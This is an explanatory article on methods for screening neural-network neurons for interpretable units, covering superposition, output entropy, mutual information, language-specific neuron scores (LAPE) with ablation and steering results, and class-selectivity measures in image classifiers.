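# Screening neurons for interpretable units with saliency, Jacobians, mutual information, weight spectra and entropy

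## What it means to screen neurons for interpretable units

An artificial neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in a layer computes one number in the new list. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In trained networks, some neurons activate for one nameable thing, such as a curve in a picture or a passage of French, but many activate for mixtures that nobody can summarize. A screen is a score that a program computes for every neuron to help researchers pick candidates of the first kind for closer study.

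Current language models are transformers, and their neurons sit in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block of each layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives the activation of neuron j as σ(w_j · x + b_j), where x is the block's input vector, w_j the neuron's input weights, b_j its bias and σ the nonlinearity. The neuron then multiplies this activation by its output weights and adds the result to the block's output. The input weights therefore determine what activates the neuron, and the output weights determine its downstream effect. Researchers use the word "neuron" more loosely for image networks. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that many papers call a whole filter a neuron, although its output is a map across the image, while other researchers use the word only for one position in that map.

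Screens exist because networks have too many neurons to read one by one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its open language models, the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. That makes 458,752 neurons for Llama 3.1 8B, and a person who gave each of them one minute would need more than 7,600 hours. (Llama's blocks use a gated design: a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through a smooth nonlinearity.)

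### A network with four neurons

A much smaller network is enough to show what each measurement computes. It has two inputs. The first, x1, is 1 when feature A is present and 0 when it is absent, and x2 does the same for feature B. All four combinations are equally likely. A and B have nothing to do with each other: A might be Korean text in a document and B a web request. Four neurons read these inputs:

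- neuron A = ReLU(2x1 − 1)
- neuron AND = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 3)
- neuron OR = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 1)
- neuron B = ReLU(2x2 − 1)

| x1 | x2 | Neuron A | Neuron AND | Neuron OR | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Neurons A and B each track one feature. The AND neuron activates only when both features are present. The OR neuron activates when either feature is present, and three times as strongly when both are.

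### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

For screening, a feature is a property of the input that a person could recognise and name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* but were not satisfied with it, because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist yet understands. They leaned towards defining a feature as any property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to use in a screen, where somebody eventually has to look at a neuron and say what it responds to.

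A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Neuron OR is polysemantic, and real networks contain stranger examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

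Part of the explanation may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of them. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

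Storing features in a pentagon works only if non-neighbouring features are rarely active together. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, 72 degrees from its neighbours, and the network reads a feature by projecting the current activation onto that feature's arrow. When one feature is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero. When two non-neighbouring features are active, the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62, which stays positive after the bias, while the two active features have readings of only 0.19 each, which the bias and ReLU set to zero.

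A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Minimising this loss in training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap in storage. Neuron OR is also polysemantic without superposition, since the example network has more neurons than features.

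A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an add-on that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 directions for a 512-neuron layer. Many researchers turned to SAEs because they expected each direction, unlike each neuron, to correspond to one feature. Researchers still use neurons, partly because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that accounting for a model's behaviour on a grammar task takes about as few neurons as SAE features.

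### Why the nonlinearity singles out neurons

If features can lie in any direction, looking along the neurons' axes needs a justification. In a layer with no nonlinearity, one could multiply the output by any invertible matrix M and build the inverse of M into the next layer's weights. The network would compute the same function, but the layer's coordinates would mean something else. Elhage and colleagues apply this argument to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and see no reason to study one coordinate rather than any other direction.

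A ReLU on each neuron prevents this manoeuvre. On the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, neurons A and B have values 1 and −1 before the ReLU, and 1 and 0 after it. If we instead represent the two values by their sum and difference, 0 and 2, the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Converting back to the original coordinates then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the function has changed. The axes along which a network applies its nonlinearity are therefore not interchangeable with other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features somewhat more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee it, and superposition makes alignment less likely.

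There is small-scale experimental evidence for this incentive. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on simple images. Their activation function acted along directions other than the neurons' axes. In one network with 24 neurons, it acted along 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around these directions or their opposites, and Bird saw no alignment with the neurons' axes. So neurons seem to be special because of the activation function. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), notes that the experiment had no comparison with functions that favour no direction, so it could not establish whether the choice of function also causes representations to break up into discrete clusters.

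An axis can also stand out for reasons unrelated to any feature. The residual stream of a transformer is the running total to which every block adds its output. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. This is surprising because blocks read and write the stream through arbitrary linear maps, which should not favor any coordinate. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the effect vanished from small models when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. Unusual statistics along one axis are therefore weak evidence on their own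 that the axis represents an interpretable feature.

### Clancy's question of October 2023

In the LessWrong post *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, Clancy (2023) asked how to separate neurons that represent something in the input from neurons with another role, such as spreading data into more dimensions so that later layers can divide it more easily. Clancy, who said interpretability was not his day job and invited correction, guessed that feature-recognising neurons are nearly linear. Their output should be close to a weighted sum of what they detect, while neurons that transform the data should do so nonlinearly. He proposed looking for near-linearity with some combination of six measurements.

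| Measurement | What Clancy hoped to learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Linearity score | A high R² in a regression of output on input marks a candidate |
| Saliency maps | Which parts of an input the neuron depends on; a check on the other methods |
| Mutual information | How closely the neuron's output goes with the input or the label |
| Jacobian matrix | How small changes in each input dimension move the output |
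| Eigenvalue spectrum | Clues to the neuron's role from its weights |
| Entropy | Low for neurons that represent, high for neurons that transform |

He tested none of them. Two days later Charlie Steiner posted the only answer, which suggested the recent work of Chris Olah's group and linked the papers on superposition, privileged bases and sparse autoencoders. Clancy thanked him, and there were no further replies.

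If superposition is common, many features have no neuron of their own, and a score computed for each neuron separately cannot find them. The argument about privileged bases is also hard to reconcile with the linearity guess, because a layer made only of exactly linear neurons would have no privileged basis. Regression and the input Jacobian can test that guess directly. Clancy himself noted that neurons that merely pass information along would look linear too, and he proposed recognising them by their reliance on a single input. In the example network, that rule would dismiss neuron A as a relay, although nothing in the network detects feature A more cleanly.

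Still, the list fairly represents the methods people use, and most of them have had some use on real networks. Their results are hard to compare because the methods do not all measure the same property.

### Interpretable, selective, important

A neuron is interpretable if a short description predicts its activations well, both on inputs that activate it and on inputs that do not. A common shortcut is to look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. For neuron OR, that is the input with both features present, so someone using the shortcut would describe the neuron as "A and B together". That description is right for neuron AND, but for OR it is wrong on two of the four inputs, the ones with exactly one feature present.

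Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to one class or concept and to no other among those tested, so it depends on what is tested. Neuron OR is perfectly selective for A on a dataset that never contains feature B. Neuron AND is selective for A on any dataset, in the sense that it never activates without A, but predicting its activation from the presence of A gives the wrong answer whenever A appears without B.

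A neuron's importance is how much the model's output changes when someone alters the neuron. The simplest alteration is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its average. Activations alone don't reveal importance. If an output depended only on neuron OR, ablating neuron A would not change that output, however clean a detector A is. None of Clancy's six measurements involves altering a neuron and observing the output.

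A well-known study of image networks, described by Feucht and Bau, applied a method called network dissection to a scene classifier. For each unit, the researchers marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1% and compared them with the regions where a separate program had found a given concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by the two regions together. This measures selectivity, and a high score suggests a description of the unit, but neither shows what the unit does for the classifier. To learn that, the researchers had to intervene. When they set the "snow" unit to zero, accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10%. The more interpretable units in that classifier also tended to be the more important ones, but the researchers needed ablation to find this out. Neuroscientists make the same distinction. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024)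 list functional selectivity and causal manipulation as separate methods for studying brains, and warn that the activity of single neurons is often not enough to explain a computation.

### Score, threshold, baseline, check

Whatever property it targets, a usable screen has a score for every neuron, a threshold for selecting candidates, a baseline for the score expected when there is nothing to find, and a check that does not rely on the score. The baseline matters more as models grow because more neurons can pass by chance. A threshold that one neuron in a thousand passes by chance would admit about 459 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

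The search by Gurnee and colleagues for "universal" neurons has all these parts. They took five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights, on the theory that a neuron which reappears in every one of them is more likely to be monosemantic. For each neuron i in the first model they found its highest correlation, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with any neuron in each of the other models. They then repeated the search against randomly rotated versions of the other models' layers, in which no coordinate is a real neuron. The score is the average difference:

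excess correlation of i = mean over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a rotated coordinate)

This baseline suits the problem well because it tests whether neurons match better than arbitrary directions would. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons scored above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues say they had no principled reason for choosing that cut-off, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study by another team, tried 0.4 and 0.6 as well as 0.5.

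To check the screen, Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons that passed and found that most had a clear interpretation. For example, some activate for a particular letter, and others activate when the previous token contains a comma. Examining only these neurons can reveal false alarms but not misses, because it doesn't show how many neurons below 0.5 would have looked just as clear. The later study also tested importance by setting universal neurons and a control group of other neurons to zero.

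How impressive a screen's hits are depends on how common interpretable neurons are. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an estimate from 2023. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, and the explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. A better explainer might well raise that figure, so it depends on the quality of GPT-4's explanations as well as on GPT-2's neurons. With the same explainer and threshold, a screen has to beat the 1.7% success rate of picking neurons at random.

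## Output entropy and entropy across languages

Clancy's rule was low entropy for neurons that represent something and high entropy for neurons that transform data. The entropy of a quantity is the average uncertainty about its value. If a quantity Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y)

where the sum runs over every value that occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has 0.811 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

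A neuron's output entropy is the entropy of its activation over a set of inputs. Exact activation values rarely repeat, so researchers first divide the range of activations into intervals, called bins, and use the share of inputs in each bin as its probability. The coarsest useful choice has two bins, firing (an activation above zero) and not firing.

### What output entropy measures

All four inputs of the example network are equally likely, so its entropies follow directly from the table of activations. The last row adds a dead neuron, which never fires.

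| Neuron | Inputs on which it fires | Entropy of firing or not (bits) | Entropy of exact values (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 of 4 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| OR | 3 of 4 | 0.811 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

With two bins, Clancy's rule fails. AND is a clean detector of "both features present" and OR is polysemantic, but they have the same entropy. This is because AND fires on a quarter of the inputs and OR is silent on a quarter. Neurons A and B, which each track a single feature, have higher entropy than OR. The dead neuron represents nothing and has the lowest entropy.

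The entropy of firing depends only on how often a neuron fires. A neuron that detects one feature present in half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. A polysemantic neuron that fires for ten unrelated features, each present in one input out of a thousand and never two at once, fires on 1% of inputs and has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A rule that selects low-entropy neurons would rank the polysemantic neuron far above the single-feature one.

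When entropy is computed from exact activation values, OR has the highest entropy in the table, as the rule requires, but the rule also penalises neurons that track one feature by degrees. OR's activation is 0 on one input, 1 on two and 3 on one, which gives 1.5 bits. If a neuron's activation equals the intensity of a single feature with eight equally likely levels, its entropy is 3 bits, twice that of OR.

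The binning can also change which inputs are grouped together. With two bins of equal width between 0 and 3, OR's output falls in the upper bin only when both features are present. Its entropy is again 0.811 bits, but its binned output now matches that of AND on every input. If the bins are so narrow that no two of 1,000 inputs produce activations in the same bin, every neuron has an entropy of log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, regardless of what it computes. Output entropy may still be useful for other purposes, such as ranking neurons for ablation, but it does not identify neurons that represent something.

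### Mutual information with the input

Clancy also proposed mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average entropy that Y still has once we know X. If we know whether feature A is present, we know whether neuron A fires, so the mutual information between them is the full 1 bit. Knowing whether feature B is present doesn't reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty about neuron A, so their mutual information is zero.

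A trained network is normally deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activation. So when X is the whole input, H(Y | X) is zero and I(X; Y) equals H(Y). Computing the mutual information then adds no information beyond the entropy. For both AND and OR, the mutual information between the whole input and the neuron's firing is 0.811 bits.

For continuous activations, mutual information with the input is generally infinite. For example, a ReLU neuron might be zero on half of its inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest. If we give zero its own bin and divide the positive range into k equal bins, the entropy is 1 + ½ log2 k. This is 1 bit for one positive bin, 3 bits for 16 and 6 bits for 1,024, and it grows without limit as the bins shrink. Any finite figure for such a neuron therefore depends on the bin width. Adding random noise to the activation also makes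 the figure finite, but it then depends on the amount of noise.

Both measurements become more informative when they involve something narrower than the whole input, such as a label that somebody has attached to it.

### Entropy across languages

The best-known screen of this kind is used to find neurons that fire mainly on text in one language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) scored neurons by language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They computed it on several open language models, including three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages.

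For every neuron, they first measured the fraction of tokens in each language k on which it fires, p_k. In LLaMA-2, whose neurons multiply two numbers together, they counted a neuron as firing when the number that has passed through the nonlinearity is positive. They then divided each fraction by the sum of the fractions over all languages, so that the results q_k add up to 1, and took the entropy:

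q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K)

LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k

Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of French tokens, 5% of Spanish tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. These fractions already add up to 1, and their entropy is 0.57 bits. A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has an entropy of log2 3, or 1.58 bits, the maximum for three languages.

LAPE is an entropy over language labels, whereas output entropy measures uncertainty about a neuron's activation. If every language supplies the same number of tokens, q_k is the probability that a token is in language k given that the neuron fired on it, so LAPE is the uncertainty about the token's language once we know the neuron fired. A low score means the neuron is selective for one or two of the languages tested.

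If feature A in the example network is Korean text, LAPE compares how often each neuron fires on Korean texts and on other texts. Neuron A fires on all Korean texts, AND fires on half of them, and neither fires on other texts, so both have a LAPE of 0. OR fires on all Korean texts and half of the others, which gives proportions of 2/3 and 1/3 and a LAPE of 0.918 bits. B fires equally often on both and has a LAPE of 1 bit. Unlike output entropy, LAPE separates AND from OR, but it doesn't separate A from AND.

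Dividing all of a neuron's firing rates by 100 leaves its LAPE unchanged, because the division cancels in q_k. A neuron that fires on 90% of French tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the other two languages scores 0.57 bits, and it still does if those rates drop to 0.9% and 0.05%. The mutual information between its firing and the language falls from about 0.57 bits (the match with LAPE is a coincidence) to about 0.003. A neuron that rarely fires can therefore get an excellent LAPE score from a handful of tokens.

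Tang and colleagues guarded against this with an activity threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all the firing rates they measured. A neuron's firing rate had to exceed the threshold in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in some language. From the neurons that passed, they selected those with the lowest LAPE, up to 1% of the model's neurons. They assigned each selected neuron to every language in which its firing rate exceeded the threshold.

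The activity threshold excludes a neuron that responds to one Korean word, however cleanly, because it fires far too rarely. A threshold of 0.515 would even exclude AND, which fires on half of the Korean texts. The number of neurons selected also reveals little about the model. The screen selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 because it was set to select 1%. It would select a similar number from a model whose neurons had only slight language preferences, provided that enough of them passed the activity threshold.

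### Ablating the selected neurons

Tang and colleagues tested the screen by setting each language's neurons to zero and measuring the model's perplexity on recent Wikipedia articles in every language. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had set to zero. They also compared LAPE with several alternatives on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Replacing firing rates with average activations produced more interference between languages, and selecting neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens gave no clear pattern.

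They also had the largest LLaMA-2 answer general questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table's last column gives the lowest grade after ablating another language's neurons.

| Language of the question | No ablation | Random neurons | Its own neurons | Most harmful other set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
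| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

In every language, ablating that language's own neurons did the most damage, and ablating random neurons did little. The selected neurons are therefore important for their languages as well as selective. However, they are not exclusive to those languages. Ablating the Spanish neurons hurt French answers almost as much as ablating the French neurons, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their selected neurons.

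English had only 836 neurons in this model, while the other six languages each had about 5,000 to 6,200. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons dedicated to English. Most of the selected neurons were near the two ends of the model. The second of its 80 layers had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had around 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each.

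The location of these neurons varied between models. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) ran LAPE on four newer models in 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small peaks in the early layers. English again had the fewest neurons, with 61, compared with 298 for Spanish and 1,492 for Tibetan.

### Steering with the selected neurons

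If these neurons influence which language a model writes in, raising their activations should change its output. Tang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, which often answers a question in a different language from the one it was asked in. They set the neurons of the desired language to their average activation on text in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The grades GPT-4 gave the answers rose slightly for five of the six languages and fell for Vietnamese.

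Gurgurov and colleagues tried the harder task of making a model answer in a different language from the question without telling it to. They translated six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", into all 21 languages. For each pair of languages, they switched off the neurons of the question's language, added to each neuron of the target language its average activation on that language, and used a separate program to identify the language of the answer. This method succeeded in 42% of cases with the most selective 1% of neurons and in 55% with the top 5%. Replacing activations, as Tang and colleagues had done, succeeded in 43% of cases with the top 5%. Steering by the difference between average activations on the target language and on all the others succeeded in 51%, so a large part of the success did not depend on the particular method Gurgurov and colleagues used.

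Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) report a much higher success rate in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. They gave models incomplete factual statements in one language and compared the probability of the correct answer in that language with its probability in a target language. Starting from Indonesian, they raised the activations of the target-language neurons to the highest sentence average recorded on that language. This made the target-language answer relatively more likely in 89 to 92% of cases, averaged over 14 languages in each of three small models.

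This measure is lenient because any shift counts as a success, even if the model would still give the Indonesian answer. Setting the target language's neurons to zero, which should switch them off, also counted as a success in about 41% of cases. In Google's Gemma 2, zeroing the English neurons moved the balance towards English every time. This may be because the smooth nonlinearities in these models give small negative values when a neuron is off, so setting it to zero raises its activation slightly. The 55% from Gurgurov and colleagues is a better guide to how often the output language changes, although it is based on six questions.

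Other tests by Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that the neurons affect the choice of language more than the ability to use it. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to translate from English without naming the target language. Raising the Indonesian neurons increased its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, from 1.1 to 25.0. When the prompt named Indonesian, this increased the score only from 21.3 to 23.4. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, raising a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model. On one of these tests, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, raising a different language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

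Training only the selected neurons can also improve a model's performance in their languages. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, used LAPE to select neurons for 12 languages with little training data, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. They then trained only the weights attached to those neurons, which make up between 0.2 and 1% of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this improved performance in those languages more than training an equal number of random neurons or the whole model did. The average score on general benchmarks fell only from 63.1 to 63.0.

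Ablation, steering and training show that LAPE finds neurons with a real connection to particular languages. But "French" may not be a good description of such a neuron, because it could be responding to a common French ending, an accent or a style of writing.

### LAPE on sparse autoencoder features

LAPE needs only a record of when a unit fires, so it also works on the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied it to about two million such features in Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages. They changed the filters because these features fire much less often than neurons. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its firing rate in every other language had to be less than half its highest rate.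 They found 540 language-specific features, most of them in the middle and late layers.

To test whether these features could be described, one language model then wrote an explanation of each feature from examples that activated it, and another used the explanation to guess whether the feature was active in new examples. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Features with lower entropy tended to have better explanations, though the correlation was only moderate. This is some direct evidence that low entropy over labels goes with interpretability, but for SAE features rather than neurons.

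According to the descriptions, one "Japanese" feature responded strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words, and a "Turkish" feature also responded to verb endings common in Romance languages. LAPE measures how often a unit fires, not how strongly, so a unit can fire mostly on one language and still have its highest activations on another. Features that did favour one language were often described as responding to only some uses of it. For example, Andrylie and colleagues describe one English feature that responds to conversation and another that responds to formal writing.

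A Thai feature responded to the word "Thailand". But the filters select only features that are active on more than a tenth of the tokens in their language, so this description can fit only the feature's strongest activations. Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations rely on the strongest examples and miss weaker ones. This is why the guesses found only 64% of the examples on which a feature was active, although 85% of the examples they flagged were correct.

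Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing SAE features did most of its damage to one language, while suppressing neurons had less isolated effects. In Llama 3.2 1B, the features were also much better than neurons at identifying the language of a text, and came close to fastText, a program built for that purpose. In Gemma 2, neurons and SAE features did about equally well, so the advantage may depend on the model or the autoencoder.

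### Language or script

A Hindi neuron might respond to Hindi or only to Devanagari, its usual script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, distinguished these possibilities by converting text into the Latin alphabet, which changes the script but keeps the words and their order. They ran LAPE separately on the original and converted text, for both neurons and SAE features, and measured the overlap between the two sets of selected units as the number in both sets divided by the number in either.

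For languages not normally written in the Latin alphabet, the units found in Llama 3.2 1B for the original text and for text converted to Latin script typically had an overlap below 0.3. The overlap between the units for converted text and those for English was close to zero. Even removing accents and other marks from the converted text replaced a large part of its set of units. The split extended beyond the first layers, where different scripts naturally produce different tokens. For neurons, the average overlap between original and converted text peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 and then fell.

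Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the script and vocabulary. The overlap with the original units was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Overlap after romanisation was also low in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, although these larger models could translate the romanised text fairly well. A failure to understand romanised Hindi is therefore unlikely to explain the low overlap.

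Some of the effect may come from LAPE itself, because the score depends on which languages are compared. Verma and colleagues converted all the non-Latin-script languages to Latin letters at once, so LAPE compared romanized Hindi with romanized Russian and Chinese. The conversion leaves English text unchanged, yet they report a group of English neurons that LAPE selected only in the original run, presumably because the text in the other languages had changed. Converting one language at a time would show how much of the change in selected neurons comes from the changed comparison. The shuffling results make it unlikely that rerunning the screen accounts for all of it.

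Verma and colleagues then altered groups of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and measured perplexity as a multiple of its normal value. They set the neurons in the shuffling groups to zero. For the conversion groups, they replaced the activations on English text with averages from Hindi text, and vice versa. Altering random neurons gave multiples between 0.95 and 1.06.

| Neurons altered | English | Hindi |
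| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected with and without shuffling | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Selected only without shuffling | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Selected with and without conversion | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Selected only without conversion | 1.50 | 0.31 |

The model had switched to writing English, so the figure of 0.31 does not show an improvement. In the larger Llama 3 8B, altering the corresponding Hindi neurons multiplied perplexity by 7.74. Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons most necessary for generating text are those that persist when the surface form changes. Their figures support this for word order but are evidence against it for script, because the neurons tied to the original script had much larger effects than those that persisted after the conversion.

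Script also appears to matter in an example from Tang and colleagues. They ablated the neurons for Simplified Chinese in the largest LLaMA-2 and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the view from Mount Everest. It answered in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters, so it could still write Chinese, but no longer in the script of the question. A low LAPE score for Hindi or Chinese is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents the language rather than its script, and "text in Devanagari" may often be a better description than "Hindi".

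### Entropy neurons

An "entropy neuron" is a neuron that changes the entropy of a language model's output, the list of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 during their search for universal neurons.

An entropy neuron has large output weights, but the vector it adds to the residual stream does little to raise any token's score above another's. Its effect comes from the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the whole stream to a standard size. When the neuron adds a large vector, everything else in the stream shrinks, and so do the differences between token scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, an entropy of 0.53 bits. If the neuron halves the scores to 1 and 0, the same token remains more likely, but the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27 and the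 entropy rises to 0.84 bits. Because this role depends on the neuron's output weights, neither its output entropy nor its LAPE shows whether it has the role.

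## Mutual information with class labels in small image classifiers

Every image in a classifier's training data has a class label, so researchers can measure how informative each neuron's activation is about the class. From 2018 on, several groups disagreed about whether the classifier depends on the most informative neurons. They were debating importance more than interpretability, but their work also showed that a screen can produce opposite results depending on which neurons it compares.

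Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored the neurons of three networks. One had two hidden layers and classified MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The other two were convolutional networks, which apply each filter at every position in an image. An 11-layer network classified CIFAR-10, small colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and a 50-layer network classified the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, they treated the whole output map of a filter as one neuron and averaged its activation over the map. Their score was a selectivity index:

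selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average activation on every class and 1 if it activates for only one class.

Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. On ImageNet, zeroing selective neurons did no more damage than zeroing unselective ones. Mutual information with the class was also a poor predictor of importance overall, though the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos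 and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective neurons may mislead. They noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

### Three scores from information theory

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, returned to the question with three scores. They divided each neuron's activation into two bins, which for a ReLU neuron means firing or not firing. If T is the binned activation and Y the class, the scores are:

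- entropy, H(T)
- mutual information with the class, I(T; Y)
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity, the largest value over all classes y of Σ P(t | y) log2 [P(t | y) / P(t)], where the sum runs over the bins t

The sum in the third score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the neuron's behaviour on one class differs from its behaviour on all images together. Mutual information is the average of this divergence over the classes, weighted by how common each class is. KL selectivity is the divergence's maximum over the classes.

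Mutual information and KL selectivity can rank neurons differently. Suppose the ten digits are equally common. A neuron that fires on every 7 and nothing else has 0.469 bits of mutual information with the class and a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits. A neuron that fires on every even digit and nothing else scores 1 bit on both measures, so it ranks higher by mutual information but lower by KL selectivity.

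If the class label in the example network is whether feature A is present, the scores are as follows, with two bins for the last two columns.

| Neuron | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| OR | 0.6 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is present, AND fires half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. When A is absent, AND never fires, which leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and subtracting this from AND's entropy of 0.811 bits gives 0.311 bits of mutual information with A. OR has the same mutual information because it always fires when A is present and fires half the time when A is absent. The selectivity index gives AND a perfect score because AND never fires without A.

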